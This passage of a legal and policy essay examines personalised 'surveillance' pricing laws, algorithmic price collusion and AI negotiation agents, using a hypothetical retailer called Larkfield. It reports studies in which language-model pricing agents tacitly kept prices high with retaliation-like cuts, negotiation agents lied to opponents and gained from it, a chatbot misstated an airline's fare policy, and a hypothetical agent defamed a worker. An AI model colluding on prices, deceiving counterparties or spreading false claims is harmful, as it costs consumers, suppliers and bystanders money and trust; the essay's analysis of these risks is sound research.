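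Seventy-four percent of the items appeared at more than one price. At one store in Seattle, a box of crackers cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89, a difference of 23 percent, according to GMA's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025). Everybody shopped at the same time, so a change in demand or a new delivery could not explain the gap.

Instacart, which had bought the AI price-testing company Eversight in 2022, replied that its prices never changed in real time. It said that ten retailers ran price tests in the app and that shops had long tested prices in physical stores (CBS, 2025). The comparison is partly fair, but a customer in a physical store can at least see that the next person pays the same.

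The test does not show that Instacart used anyone's personal data to choose the prices. The screenshots would have looked the same if the app had assigned prices at random to see which sold best. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) estimates that the practice could cost a family as much as $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the higher prices, but random assignment would give most families the lower prices about as often.

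Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the results became widely known. The programme was meant to help retailers learn what prices customers would accept, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

Another investigation gives a clearer example of a price that depended on data about the shopper. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that a television cost $499 in the retailer Target's app when the shopper was inside the store and $599 when she was in its car park.

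### Telling the shopper

When an algorithm uses a shopper's personal data to set a price, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025, requires the business to say so beside the price in words the act prescribes. The state's attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The act applies regardless of who wrote the algorithm or whether anyone sold it, so it covers Larkfield's in-house agent when the agent shows a New Yorker a personalised price.

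Retailers challenged the act before it took effect. The National Retail Federation (2025), a trade association, argued in its complaint that the notice would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing shops to express a misleading opinion written by the government. It also said that pricing algorithms lower prices overall and that the act arbitrarily exempts large sectors.

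US courts usually let a state require factual, uncontroversial statements in commerce if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025 because the federation had not plausibly alleged a violation of its members' free speech, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The attorney general had held off enforcement during the lawsuit, and Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* told businesses that they now had to comply. The federation appealed, and the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) defended the act.

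The federation has a point about the notice's effect, though not about its accuracy. A shopper who reads that an algorithm used her data will probably suspect that she is paying more, even if the algorithm has just given her a discount. A more informative notice would fix that. The present one omits what other people pay, so she can't tell whether her price is higher or lower than theirs.

The EU has had a similar duty since May 2022, when an amendment to its Consumer Rights Directive took effect. Before a consumer buys something online or in another distance sale, the trader must tell her if it used automated decision-making to personalise the price. The trader doesn't have to reveal the data it used or the price it would otherwise have charged. The duty does not cover ordinary sales in shops, so it would not apply to an electronic shelf label that recognised a customer's phone in Larkfield's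 Lyon store, although data protection law would.

The EU duty also doesn't cover prices that move with demand if they are the same for everyone at a given moment. Unless using an account number to assign the price counts as using personal data, a random price test like Instacart's probably falls outside both this duty and New York's. Two shoppers could then pay different prices for the same crackers without either receiving a notice.

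### The restrictions of 2026

Legislators have since moved from disclosure to bans. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counted more than 100 state and federal bills that year on pricing with personal data. By August, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey had enacted laws.

Maryland's governor signed the first of them in April, and it took effect on 1 October. It bars grocery delivery services and food retailers with stores of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to charge particular consumers more. DLA Piper's *Maryland’s dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) explains that the definition depends on whether a price is "specific to a consumer based on the consumer's personal data", wherever the retailer got the data. So a supermarket can't avoid the ban by using its own loyalty cards instead of a data broker. It can still ask customers for consent, which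 Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026) lists as an exception.

New Jersey followed in July. Its act covers groceries and applies to data a shop gathers online or through in-store sensors and cameras, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also barred shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year. Connecticut's law is broader in one respect, because it prohibits retailers in general from using personally identifiable data to set prices, according to EMARKETER's *Surveillance pricing crackdown gains momentum*.

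Seattle also adopted a ban in October 2026, and New York's City Council passed one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that New York City could fine a company up to $1,000 per violation. New York State's legislature had passed a ban in June and sent it to the governor. California's legislators were still debating one in August, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* (2026).

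| Law or bill | What makes it apply | Does it cover Larkfield's lamps? | What the shopper gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | An automated, personalised price in a distance sale | Yes, online | A notice before she buys |
| New York State's disclosure act | An algorithm sets a price using personal data | Yes | A notice beside the price |
| Maryland's act | A large food retailer or delivery service uses personal data to charge someone more | No | A ban, unless she consents or another exception applies |
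| New Jersey's act | A seller prices groceries using personal data | No | A ban |
| Connecticut's act | A retailer sets prices using personal data | Probably | A ban |
| New York City's bill | A business sets different prices using personal data | Yes | A ban, except for genuine discounts |

All six apply to setting a price, whether or not anyone sold the software. The gaps depend on which goods are sold and what kind of data is used. Under Maryland's act, Larkfield's pricing agent could charge two people in Baltimore different prices for a lamp, but a large supermarket would need their consent or another exception to do the same with bread.

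Enforcement is also narrow. Before enforcing Maryland's act, the attorney general must notify the retailer and give it 45 days to fix the problem, and shoppers cannot sue under the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law*. InfoLawGroup's *Making Sense of New Surveillance, Dynamic, and Algorithmic Pricing Laws* describes class actions that shoppers have brought in New York and Washington, D.C. under older laws against intercepting communications and deceiving consumers. To use any of these laws, a shopper still has to find out that someone else paid less.

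Discounts are the hardest thing for these laws to define. Larkfield could list its lamp at €100 and send each shopper a personal discount of between 20 and 40 percent. Every shopper would then pay a personalised price that looked like a bargain. New York City's bill exempts only "bona fide" discounts that are legitimate and transparent, such as loyalty programmes and student rates, so the city would have to decide whether anyone had actually paid €100. InfoLawGroup reports that Connecticut's law covers discounts, that Maryland's does not, and that New York State's disclosure act is unclear on this point.

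### Do personalised prices help poorer buyers?

Legislators exempt discounts because personalised prices can make some people better off. Suppose ten shoppers would pay up to €80 for the lamp that costs Larkfield €40, and five poorer shoppers would pay up to €55. With one price for everybody, Larkfield earns €400 by selling ten lamps at €80, or €225 by selling fifteen at €55. It therefore charges €80, and the five poorer shoppers go without. If the agent can recognise those five and offer them the lamp for €50, they each get one and Larkfield earns another €50, while the other ten still pay €80.

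Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* makes the same argument about a coupon for a customer who has not bought a product in several months, since the discount may lead to a sale that would not otherwise happen. Small businesses may also benefit. Uber's delivery app lets restaurants target discounts using customers' searches and past orders, and the company told Kim that New York City's ban would put small restaurants at a disadvantage against national chains. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said the ban would not affect discounts.

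However, the result depends on the mix of shoppers. If only five people would pay €80 and ten would pay €55, Larkfield's best single price is €55, which earns €225, compared with €200 at €80. The agent can then do nothing for the ten, who already buy the lamp, but it can charge the other five €25 more each.

Those five need not be rich. A person may be willing to pay more because she has no car and no other shop nearby, or because she needs the product tonight. The FTC staff suggest that a tool could infer from a parent's choice of fast delivery for infant formula that she is in a hurry and less sensitive to price. An agent that maximises profit gives its discounts to people who might shop elsewhere, who already have the advantage of the time and means to do so. Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, adds that the practice gives companies another reason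 to collect personal data.

Field evidence supports both sides. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a randomised pricing experiment at a digital recruiting company to build personalised prices, then tested them on new customers. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 percent over the best single price. More than 60 percent of customers would have paid less, but customers as a group would have been worse off overall. The customers were businesses looking for staff, so the experiment doesn't show whether poorer households would pay less.

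A ban on charging more that exempts genuine discounts is a reasonable attempt to keep the benefit and prevent the harm. It works only if a regulator can establish the ordinary price, which is difficult when an agent has never charged one.

### Prices that rise together

The second harm can occur without personal data. Suppose Larkfield and one rival sell the same lamp, which costs each of them €40. Each week, 100 people are looking for this lamp. The table shows what each shop earns.

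| Larkfield's price | Rival's price | Larkfield sells | Larkfield earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €50 | 50 | €500 | €500 |
| €60 | €60 | 45 | €900 | €900 |
| €50 | €60 | 95 | €950 | €100 |

If both charge €60, Larkfield can gain €50 this week by cutting its price to €50. The rival will then probably match the cut, leaving Larkfield with €500 a week instead of €900. An agent that plans ahead and predicts this response leaves the price at €60. If the rival's agent does the same, both prices stay at €60, although the two shops have never communicated. Each week, 90 shoppers then pay €10 more than they would under ordinary competition, and ten buy nothing.

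Economists have known for decades that this can happen between human managers. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language-model agents do it too. In the main experiment, two firms each left pricing to their own GPT-4 agent. In each of 300 rounds, the agents set prices at the same time, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. Each agent had the history of the last 100 rounds and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperating or that the rival was a machine.

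The researchers used a standard model of demand, in which buyers move gradually towards the cheaper product and some buy nothing if both are expensive. Each unit cost the firms 1. Two firms that each chose the best price for a single round would then charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that controlled both would charge about 1.92.

The researchers ran 21 games with each of two sets of instructions. One told the agent not to take actions that undermined profitability, and the other reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Yet nobody in Larkfield's office would read the first instruction as a suggestion to collude.

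Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause. The agents' notes contained 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of the games, replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars and let it choose again. It set substantially higher prices than before. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, a pattern consistent with a threat of retaliation.

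Earlier experiments used Q-learning, a simpler method in which software learns by trial and error. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that such programs could learn to keep prices high. Critics replied that no sensible shop would use them, because they needed long and costly training and a competitor could easily exploit them. A language model comes already trained, so much of that objection no longer applies.

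In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the result holds with random noise, unequal demand and competition between different kinds of pricing agent, and that it also appears with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a separate 2024 experiment that showed another form of collusion. Firms run by language models sold several products and, without communicating directly, divided the markets between them, with each firm specialising and leaving the rest to its rival.

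All of this happened in simulated markets, most with few sellers and steady demand. A real furniture shop has dozens of competitors, some of whom cut prices for reasons no agent would predict. *Institutional AI* notes that even among Q-learning programs, how stable high prices are depends on timing and on what the agents can observe.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. They could not observe adoption, so they inferred it from changes in how the stations set prices. The pattern is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

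### Why antitrust law looks for an agreement

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two managers commit a crime if they meet and agree to charge €60, but not if each reads the other's website and decides not to cut the price. The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that this kind of tacit coordination is not in itself unlawful.

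The reason is practical. A court can order companies to stop meeting or exchanging messages, but it can hardly order a shop to ignore a price in its rival's window. The alternative would be for judges to decide what a lamp should cost. Companies also need to know in advance what the law forbids, and no company could follow a rule against noticing its competitors.

A shared vendor can provide the missing agreement between competitors. RealPage, a Texas company, sold software that recommended rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private rent and lease data, and that the software used the pooled data to recommend a rent for each apartment. If so, landlords received advice based partly on data that their competitors might never have shown them directly. RealPage denied that this was illegal and said that landlords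 were free to reject its recommendations.

In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a settlement in the case against RealPage. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends a rent, to train its models on such data only once the data is at least twelve months old, and to accept a monitor. In a separate class action, Greystar, the country's largest landlord, and more than twenty others agreed to pay tenants over $141 million. The settlements did not decide whether the arrangement broke the law.

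Buying pricing software from the same vendor as a competitor is not enough on its own to make a company liable for restraining competition. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels that used pricing software from the same company. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the hotels' licences for the software did not themselves restrain competition. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels remained free to set their own prices.

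California amended its antitrust law with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. According to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*, the law bans the use of common pricing algorithms in anticompetitive agreements. A common pricing algorithm is a method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law also forbids anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting the price it recommends.

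AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint must still make an agreement plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the sellers acted independently. This helps plaintiffs because the best evidence of how an algorithm works is inside the company, and they normally get it only after a judge has let the case proceed. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* reports that Connecticut has also restricted certain tools that use competitors' data.

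These rules can apply to a vendor, but they don't require a sale. A landlords' association that wrote its own program and gave it to members for free would be in the same position as RealPage if its members used the program to carry out an agreement.

### A company with its own system and its own data

Building the agent in-house changes very little about how the law treats tailored prices, because the company still uses personal data to set them. But it can determine whether the company is liable for coordinated prices. Suppose Larkfield and its rival each build a pricing agent from scratch, and each agent sees only its own shop's sales and the other's public prices. Both agents settle on €60 for the lamp. The shops share no vendor or private data and have sent no messages, so a US court would probably find no agreement. AB 325 would not cover this case either, since the shops don't use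 a common pricing algorithm.

This is a duty gap, because antitrust law applies to both companies but forbids nothing they have done. Fish and colleagues tested a similar case, but their main experiment used the same model on both sides.

If Larkfield and its rival build their agents on the same rented model and feed it each other's public prices, they might be using a common pricing algorithm under AB 325, because the law's definition does not require the data to be private. Either shop could answer that the model is a general tool and that the shop's own instructions are the pricing method. Even if a court rejected that answer, the plaintiff would need to show an agreement or coercion, and two companies do not make an agreement by independently renting the same popular model.

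EU law is slightly wider, since it forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message about capping discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. But the court has long accepted that a company may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do, and two in-house agents that read public prices seem to be doing that.

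Fish and colleagues' results suggest that legislators would find it difficult to regulate an agent's instructions, because the wording that led to the highest prices was merely an instruction to protect profits. Testing looks more promising. Before using its agent, Larkfield could set two copies against each other in a simulated market and see whether the price settles above the competitive level. The test would cost little, but it would be only as reliable as the simulation, and none of the pricing laws described here requires it.

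Companies have some reason to understand their agents. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning matters most when investigators already suspect an agreement. But the same paper notes that in 2023 the law firm Winston & Strawn advised companies not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, since regulators or plaintiffs might treat publication as a signal to competitors. A shopper who finds the lamp at €60 in every shop therefore has little chance of learning whether that is a competitive price.

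## Who answers when an agent negotiates with customers and suppliers?

A deal that an AI agent closes binds the company that uses the agent, and the company is normally responsible for false statements the agent makes while negotiating. This is true whether the company built the agent or bought it. However, courts seldom examine whether the bargaining was fair, and a supplier that is a company can't rely on consumer or data protection law. In experiments, the side with the weaker model usually got worse terms, and in one experiment the people on that side did not notice.

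### From mandate to signed deal

Larkfield wants 200 chairs from an upholstery workshop. Before the bargaining agent sends its first email, a buyer at Larkfield gives it a mandate to pay at most €120 a chair, agree on payment between 30 and 90 days after delivery, and close any deal worth up to €25,000 without asking anyone. Larkfield won't pay more than €120 a chair because another workshop sells similar ones for that price. The upholstery workshop won't accept less than €90, but the agent doesn't know this.

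Any price between €90 and €120 leaves both sides better off than no deal. Negotiation researchers call the combined gain "the pie", which here is €30 a chair, or €6,000 in total. At €100, the workshop gets a third of the pie and Larkfield gets two thirds.

To win a larger share, the agent estimates the workshop's limit from old invoices, the cost of fabric and how quickly the workshop has made concessions so far. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, gave some test agents two extra modules for this work, one to track what the other side seemed to want and one to set goals and tactics for the next round. Larkfield's agent might open at €88 and raise its offer in small steps.

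The agent can also trade one term for another. If the workshop is short of cash, payment after 30 days instead of 90 might be worth €6 a chair to the workshop and cost Larkfield only €1.50. Both sides gain if the workshop cuts its price by €4 a chair in return for early payment.

The limits in the mandate all protect Larkfield. They stop the agent from overpaying, but not from pushing the workshop down to €90. Commercial products work in a similar way. Pactum, which sells negotiation agents, tells customers in *Capture savings* that they set the rules and thresholds before launch and that anything outside those limits goes to their own staff.

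### Walmart's small suppliers

The American retailer Walmart is the best documented early user. Buyers at large companies have no time to bargain individually with their many small suppliers, and Walmart licensed Pactum's software in 2019 to see whether the software could do it. The pandemic delayed the project until January 2021, when DeWitt revived it at Walmart International with a pilot in Canada (DeWitt, 2022). The pilot first covered things Walmart uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts.

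The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of about 100 suppliers, against a target of 20 percent, and took 11 days on average, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain, which cites an article in *Harvard Business Review*. Walmart saved 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated. It also got more time to pay, although accounts differ on whether this was an extra 35 days or 35 days in total. An extra 35 days would cost a supplier that borrows at 10 percent a year nearly another 1 percent of each invoice.

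Pactum later said that its software helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once and save 3 percent on average. About 75 percent of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. In July 2026, Procurement Magazine reported that Walmart was using the agents at scale to negotiate discounts and payment terms.

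Other large companies have followed. Pactum claims more than 50 corporate customers with $55 billion of spending "under management", a figure that probably includes purchases no agent has negotiated. One of them, Honeywell, has run more than 2,500 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists three rival vendors whose customers include Boeing and BP. It also describes a Chinese agent that haggles for people selling second-hand goods online. Nobody seems to have counted such agents independently, so the best estimate is still the 6 percent of procurement leaders who told Zycus they already used them.

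Companies differ in whether a person approves the deals their agents negotiate. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that a human expert approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk, while Walmart lets its agent settle terms for restocking cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval.

### Whom the deal binds

Under US law, Larkfield cannot escape a contract just by arguing that nobody there read the emails. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Its section 14 lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form one with a person who freely does something she has reason to know will complete the deal. The act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, but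 a court can infer that agreement from an exchange of emails.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that takes the same approach. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated system's output is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to whoever uses the system to produce it. The official guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

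Larkfield is the workshop's counterparty under all three tests, even if the agent runs on a vendor's servers. Larkfield may have a claim against the vendor, but the model law leaves that to the contract between them. Article 7 also prevents Larkfield from disowning an offer solely because it was unexpected. If the agent has a limit of €120 but agrees to €125, the workshop can normally hold Larkfield to the higher price.

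### When the offer is absurd

In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Under a long-standing rule of contract law, a person who knows that an offer must be a mistake generally can't accept it and hold the other side to it.

UNCITRAL offers countries an optional rule on this in article 8 of the model law. The other party can't rely on an agent's action if the company using the agent could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. Suppose Larkfield's agent mistakenly offers €1,000 a chair instead of €100. The workshop should realise that something has gone wrong, so it can't insist on the price. If the agent offered €125, the workshop would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the deal would stand.

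The test becomes harder to apply when both sides use agents, because a program does not "know" anything in the ordinary sense. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a trading platform led programs to exchange cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what B2C2's programmer had known. It found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake and refused to treat the trades as void. That approach suited simple programs that always did what their programmer had specified, but the engineer who writes a language model's instructions can't foresee each offer. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for establishing a party's state of mind in such cases, then left the matter to judges.

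Article 8 mainly protects the company whose agent makes a mistake. When the workshop's manager types €10 instead of €100, section 10 of the US act lets her undo the error if she acts promptly and Larkfield's agent gave her no chance to correct it. But if she accepts €91 because she misjudged the market, none of these rules will release her from the deal.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An agent can also harm an outsider by giving false information. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot advised Moffatt to book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not claim the fare after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund but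 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for its whole website, including a chatbot. Customers have no reason to think that one part of the site is more reliable than another, so Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page.

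The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt won without a lawyer, largely because of a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline barely explained its argument. But other courts would probably have reached the same result, since the opposite rule would let any company avoid liability by replacing its staff with software. The ruling is less certain to help a supplier, because the tribunal based the airline's duty of care on the relationship between a business and a consumer. A court may be less willing to find such a duty between two companies bargaining with each other.

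### What bargaining experiments found

The best evidence on whether people notice a weak agent comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company had Claude, its AI model, interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' belongings for a week without consulting them. In the version of the market that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

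In two parallel versions, each employee had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

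Employees nevertheless rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, so the experiment offers little evidence of how hard a company's agent would press a stranger. But it casts doubt on surveys in which suppliers say they like negotiating with a chatbot, because people may be content with a worse deal than they could have had.

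Liang and Xu tested a situation closer to Larkfield's. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer that knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller that didn't. In 19.2 percent of cases, the weakest models accepted contracts that left one side with a loss. Mid-range models did so in 0.6 percent of cases, and the best models never did. The researchers deliberately left out cost checks and human approval, which companies could use to catch many of these errors.

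They also found that the stronger model didn't always win. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen. The best Qwen model was capable, yet it kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. A workshop that chose it as a sales agent could therefore lose most of the gains, and standard tests of ability would not reveal that risk. In these experiments, the biggest influence on the split was how patient each agent was instructed to be.

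*PieArena* tested GPT-5 against business students who had just finished a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, the agent won an average of 60.3 percent of the value created by a deal. The students were always the sellers, so part of the agent's advantage may have come from being the buyer. In a second exercise, about a job offer with several terms, the students won 53.8 percent, which was not significantly different from an even split. People may therefore do better against an agent when there is more to negotiate than the price. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

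The benchmark also measured how often agents lied to each other, with another model as judge. The lie rate was about 11 percent for Grok 4 and about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the value being negotiated. Several models lied more often when they negotiated only over price, probably because claims about costs, urgency and rival quotes are hard to check.

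Older models made cruder mistakes. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had buyer and seller agents haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Some buyer agents revealed their budgets when asked and then paid more than the list price. Weak buyer agents paid up to 2 percent more than strong ones, and weak seller agents earned 7 to 14 percent less. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that such exploitation persisted in newer models.

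### Lies, threats and unfair terms

Once the workshop has a contract with Larkfield, three sets of rules might help it challenge how the agent bargained. The first covers misrepresentation. Suppose the agent falsely writes that a rival workshop has quoted €94, and the upholstery workshop drops its price to €93. In most US states, the workshop could cancel the contract because the false statement was material, even if nobody at Larkfield meant to deceive it. This helps when a model invented the quote. But cancelling is of little use after the workshop has delivered 200 chairs, and damages are harder to get because it would generally have to show that Larkfield was at fault.

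The workshop also has to find out that the quote was false, which it could learn only from Larkfield's records. Even then, some untrue statements are lawful. If the agent writes that €95 is the most Larkfield can pay, many courts would treat the claim as ordinary bargaining. A buyer also does not normally have to reveal that it pays other workshops more. UNCITRAL considered requiring companies to disclose information about their automated systems, but its final model law only preserves any such duties in other laws. The EU AI Act requires disclosure that an agent is a machine, but not disclosure of its instructions.

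Duress covers improper threats that leave the other side no reasonable alternative. Larkfield's agent might threaten to withhold €18,000 that Larkfield already owes the workshop unless the workshop lowers the price of the next order. If the workshop would go bankrupt without the money, a court could well set the new deal aside. But if the agent threatens only to buy elsewhere, it is doing what any customer may do, even if the workshop depends on Larkfield for most of its sales.

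Rules on unfair trading practices come closest to regulating the bargain itself, but their coverage is uneven. A 2019 EU directive protects suppliers of food and farm products from larger buyers. It bans long payment delays, late cancellation of orders for perishable goods and threats of retaliation. It would protect a strawberry grower selling to a supermarket's agent, but not a workshop selling chairs.

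The EU's 2011 directive on late payment, which does cover chairs, allows businesses to agree on payment terms longer than 60 days only if the contract expressly says so and the term is not grossly unfair to the supplier. Larkfield's agent can get express agreement to 90 days with one line in an email, so the workshop's case would depend on whether a court considers 90 days grossly unfair.

French law goes further by making a company liable if it subjects a business partner to obligations that create a significant imbalance between them. Courts consider whether the partner had a real chance to negotiate. If an agent rejected every attempt to change the payment date, that would be good evidence of such an imbalance, and the workshop would have its own copy of the emails. US law has no general equivalent for businesses. Judges can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, but they rarely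 do so for a company, and the duty of good faith in sales law covers performing a contract, not negotiating one.

| Protection | Consumer buying a sofa | Self-employed upholsterer | Supplier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract rules on mistake, misrepresentation and duress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU consumer law on unfair terms and practices | Yes | Not when she is trading | No |
| EU data protection rights | Yes | Yes, for data about her | No, though its staff have them |
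| EU late-payment rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU rules on unfair trading in food | No | Only if she sells food or farm products to a larger buyer | Only if it sells food or farm products to a larger buyer |

Even the consumer has no general right to a fair price, because EU law on unfair terms doesn't let courts review a price that the seller has stated clearly. The supplier is even worse off. It can't ask what data Larkfield's agent holds about its finances or how the agent used them, although those data may have determined the price. People who have no contract with Larkfield, such as the workshop's fabric supplier, can't use most of these rules.

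### Can suppliers look after themselves?

Defenders of the present rules usually argue that businesses don't need protection from each other. Businesses bargain routinely, can take advice and can refuse a bad offer, as some of the suppliers in Walmart's pilot presumably did. If judges could reopen any hard bargain, nobody could rely on a contract, and judges have no good way to decide what a chair should cost. An agent may also let small suppliers negotiate where previously they couldn't. A workshop that once had to accept Larkfield's standard terms could now offer a lower price in exchange for earlier payment, at any hour.

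This defence is convincing for a supplier with other customers. It is weaker for a workshop that sells most of its chairs to Larkfield, since a business that would close without the order can hardly refuse it. Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026), an investor's analysis, predicts that suppliers' willingness to resist buyers' agents will depend on how replaceable the suppliers are.

The company using the agent also has more information than its suppliers. Larkfield's agent may bargain with 300 workshops and learn how each responds to a deadline or a low first offer, while each workshop sees only its own emails. Human buyers also learn from experience, but they can't remember every message or test two tactics on hundreds of suppliers in the same week. The workshops can't easily pool what they know, because competitors that share their prices may break competition law.

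A workshop could use its own agent. Models are cheap to rent, and a small firm can rent the same one as a large retailer. *PieArena* found that the tracking and planning modules helped weaker models most, so better software could also narrow the gap. But the workshop would have to choose a model that bargains well as a seller, set the agent's limits correctly and check its deals for losses. If the workshop chose badly, it might not notice, just as Anthropic's employees did not.

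People might also treat the workshop's agent worse than they would a human. In an experiment with 2,234 participants, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, 2026) asked groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two members could agree on a split without the third. All the players were human, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18 percent less per round, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, and it showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

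This penalty would matter when the workshop's agent sells to human buyers. It may not arise with Larkfield, which buys through its own agent. People might also bargain harder against Larkfield's agent for the same reason, although the players in the experiment had equal power, and a small supplier has less power than Larkfield.

Businesses could instead settle some of these problems in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft circulated in May 2026, sets out standard terms for companies that use automated systems. It was written for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it. A workshop could ask Larkfield to keep a record of the agent's instructions, or to let a person review any deal within a week. A supplier that Larkfield needs might get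 such terms, but one that Larkfield can easily replace would probably have to negotiate them with the agent.

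## Can an outsider harmed by an agent sue the company?

An outsider can usually sue the company that used the agent, whether or not anyone sold it, because tort law (the general law of civil wrongs) is based on a harm and the conduct that caused it. Winning is much harder, because the company holds most of the evidence and tort law protects people's bodies and property better than their income. Agents like Larkfield's mostly cause people to lose jobs, orders and money. New EU product liability rules cover agents that companies make for their own use, but they don't cover these losses.

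### A stranger loses her work

Nadia, a hypothetical wood finisher, works alone for several small furniture workshops and has never dealt with Larkfield. While bargaining over chairs, Larkfield's agent tells two of the workshops that they could cut costs by replacing her and that she is under investigation for fraud. The agent has confused her with someone with the same name. Both workshops stop hiring her, and she loses €15,000 of work in a year.

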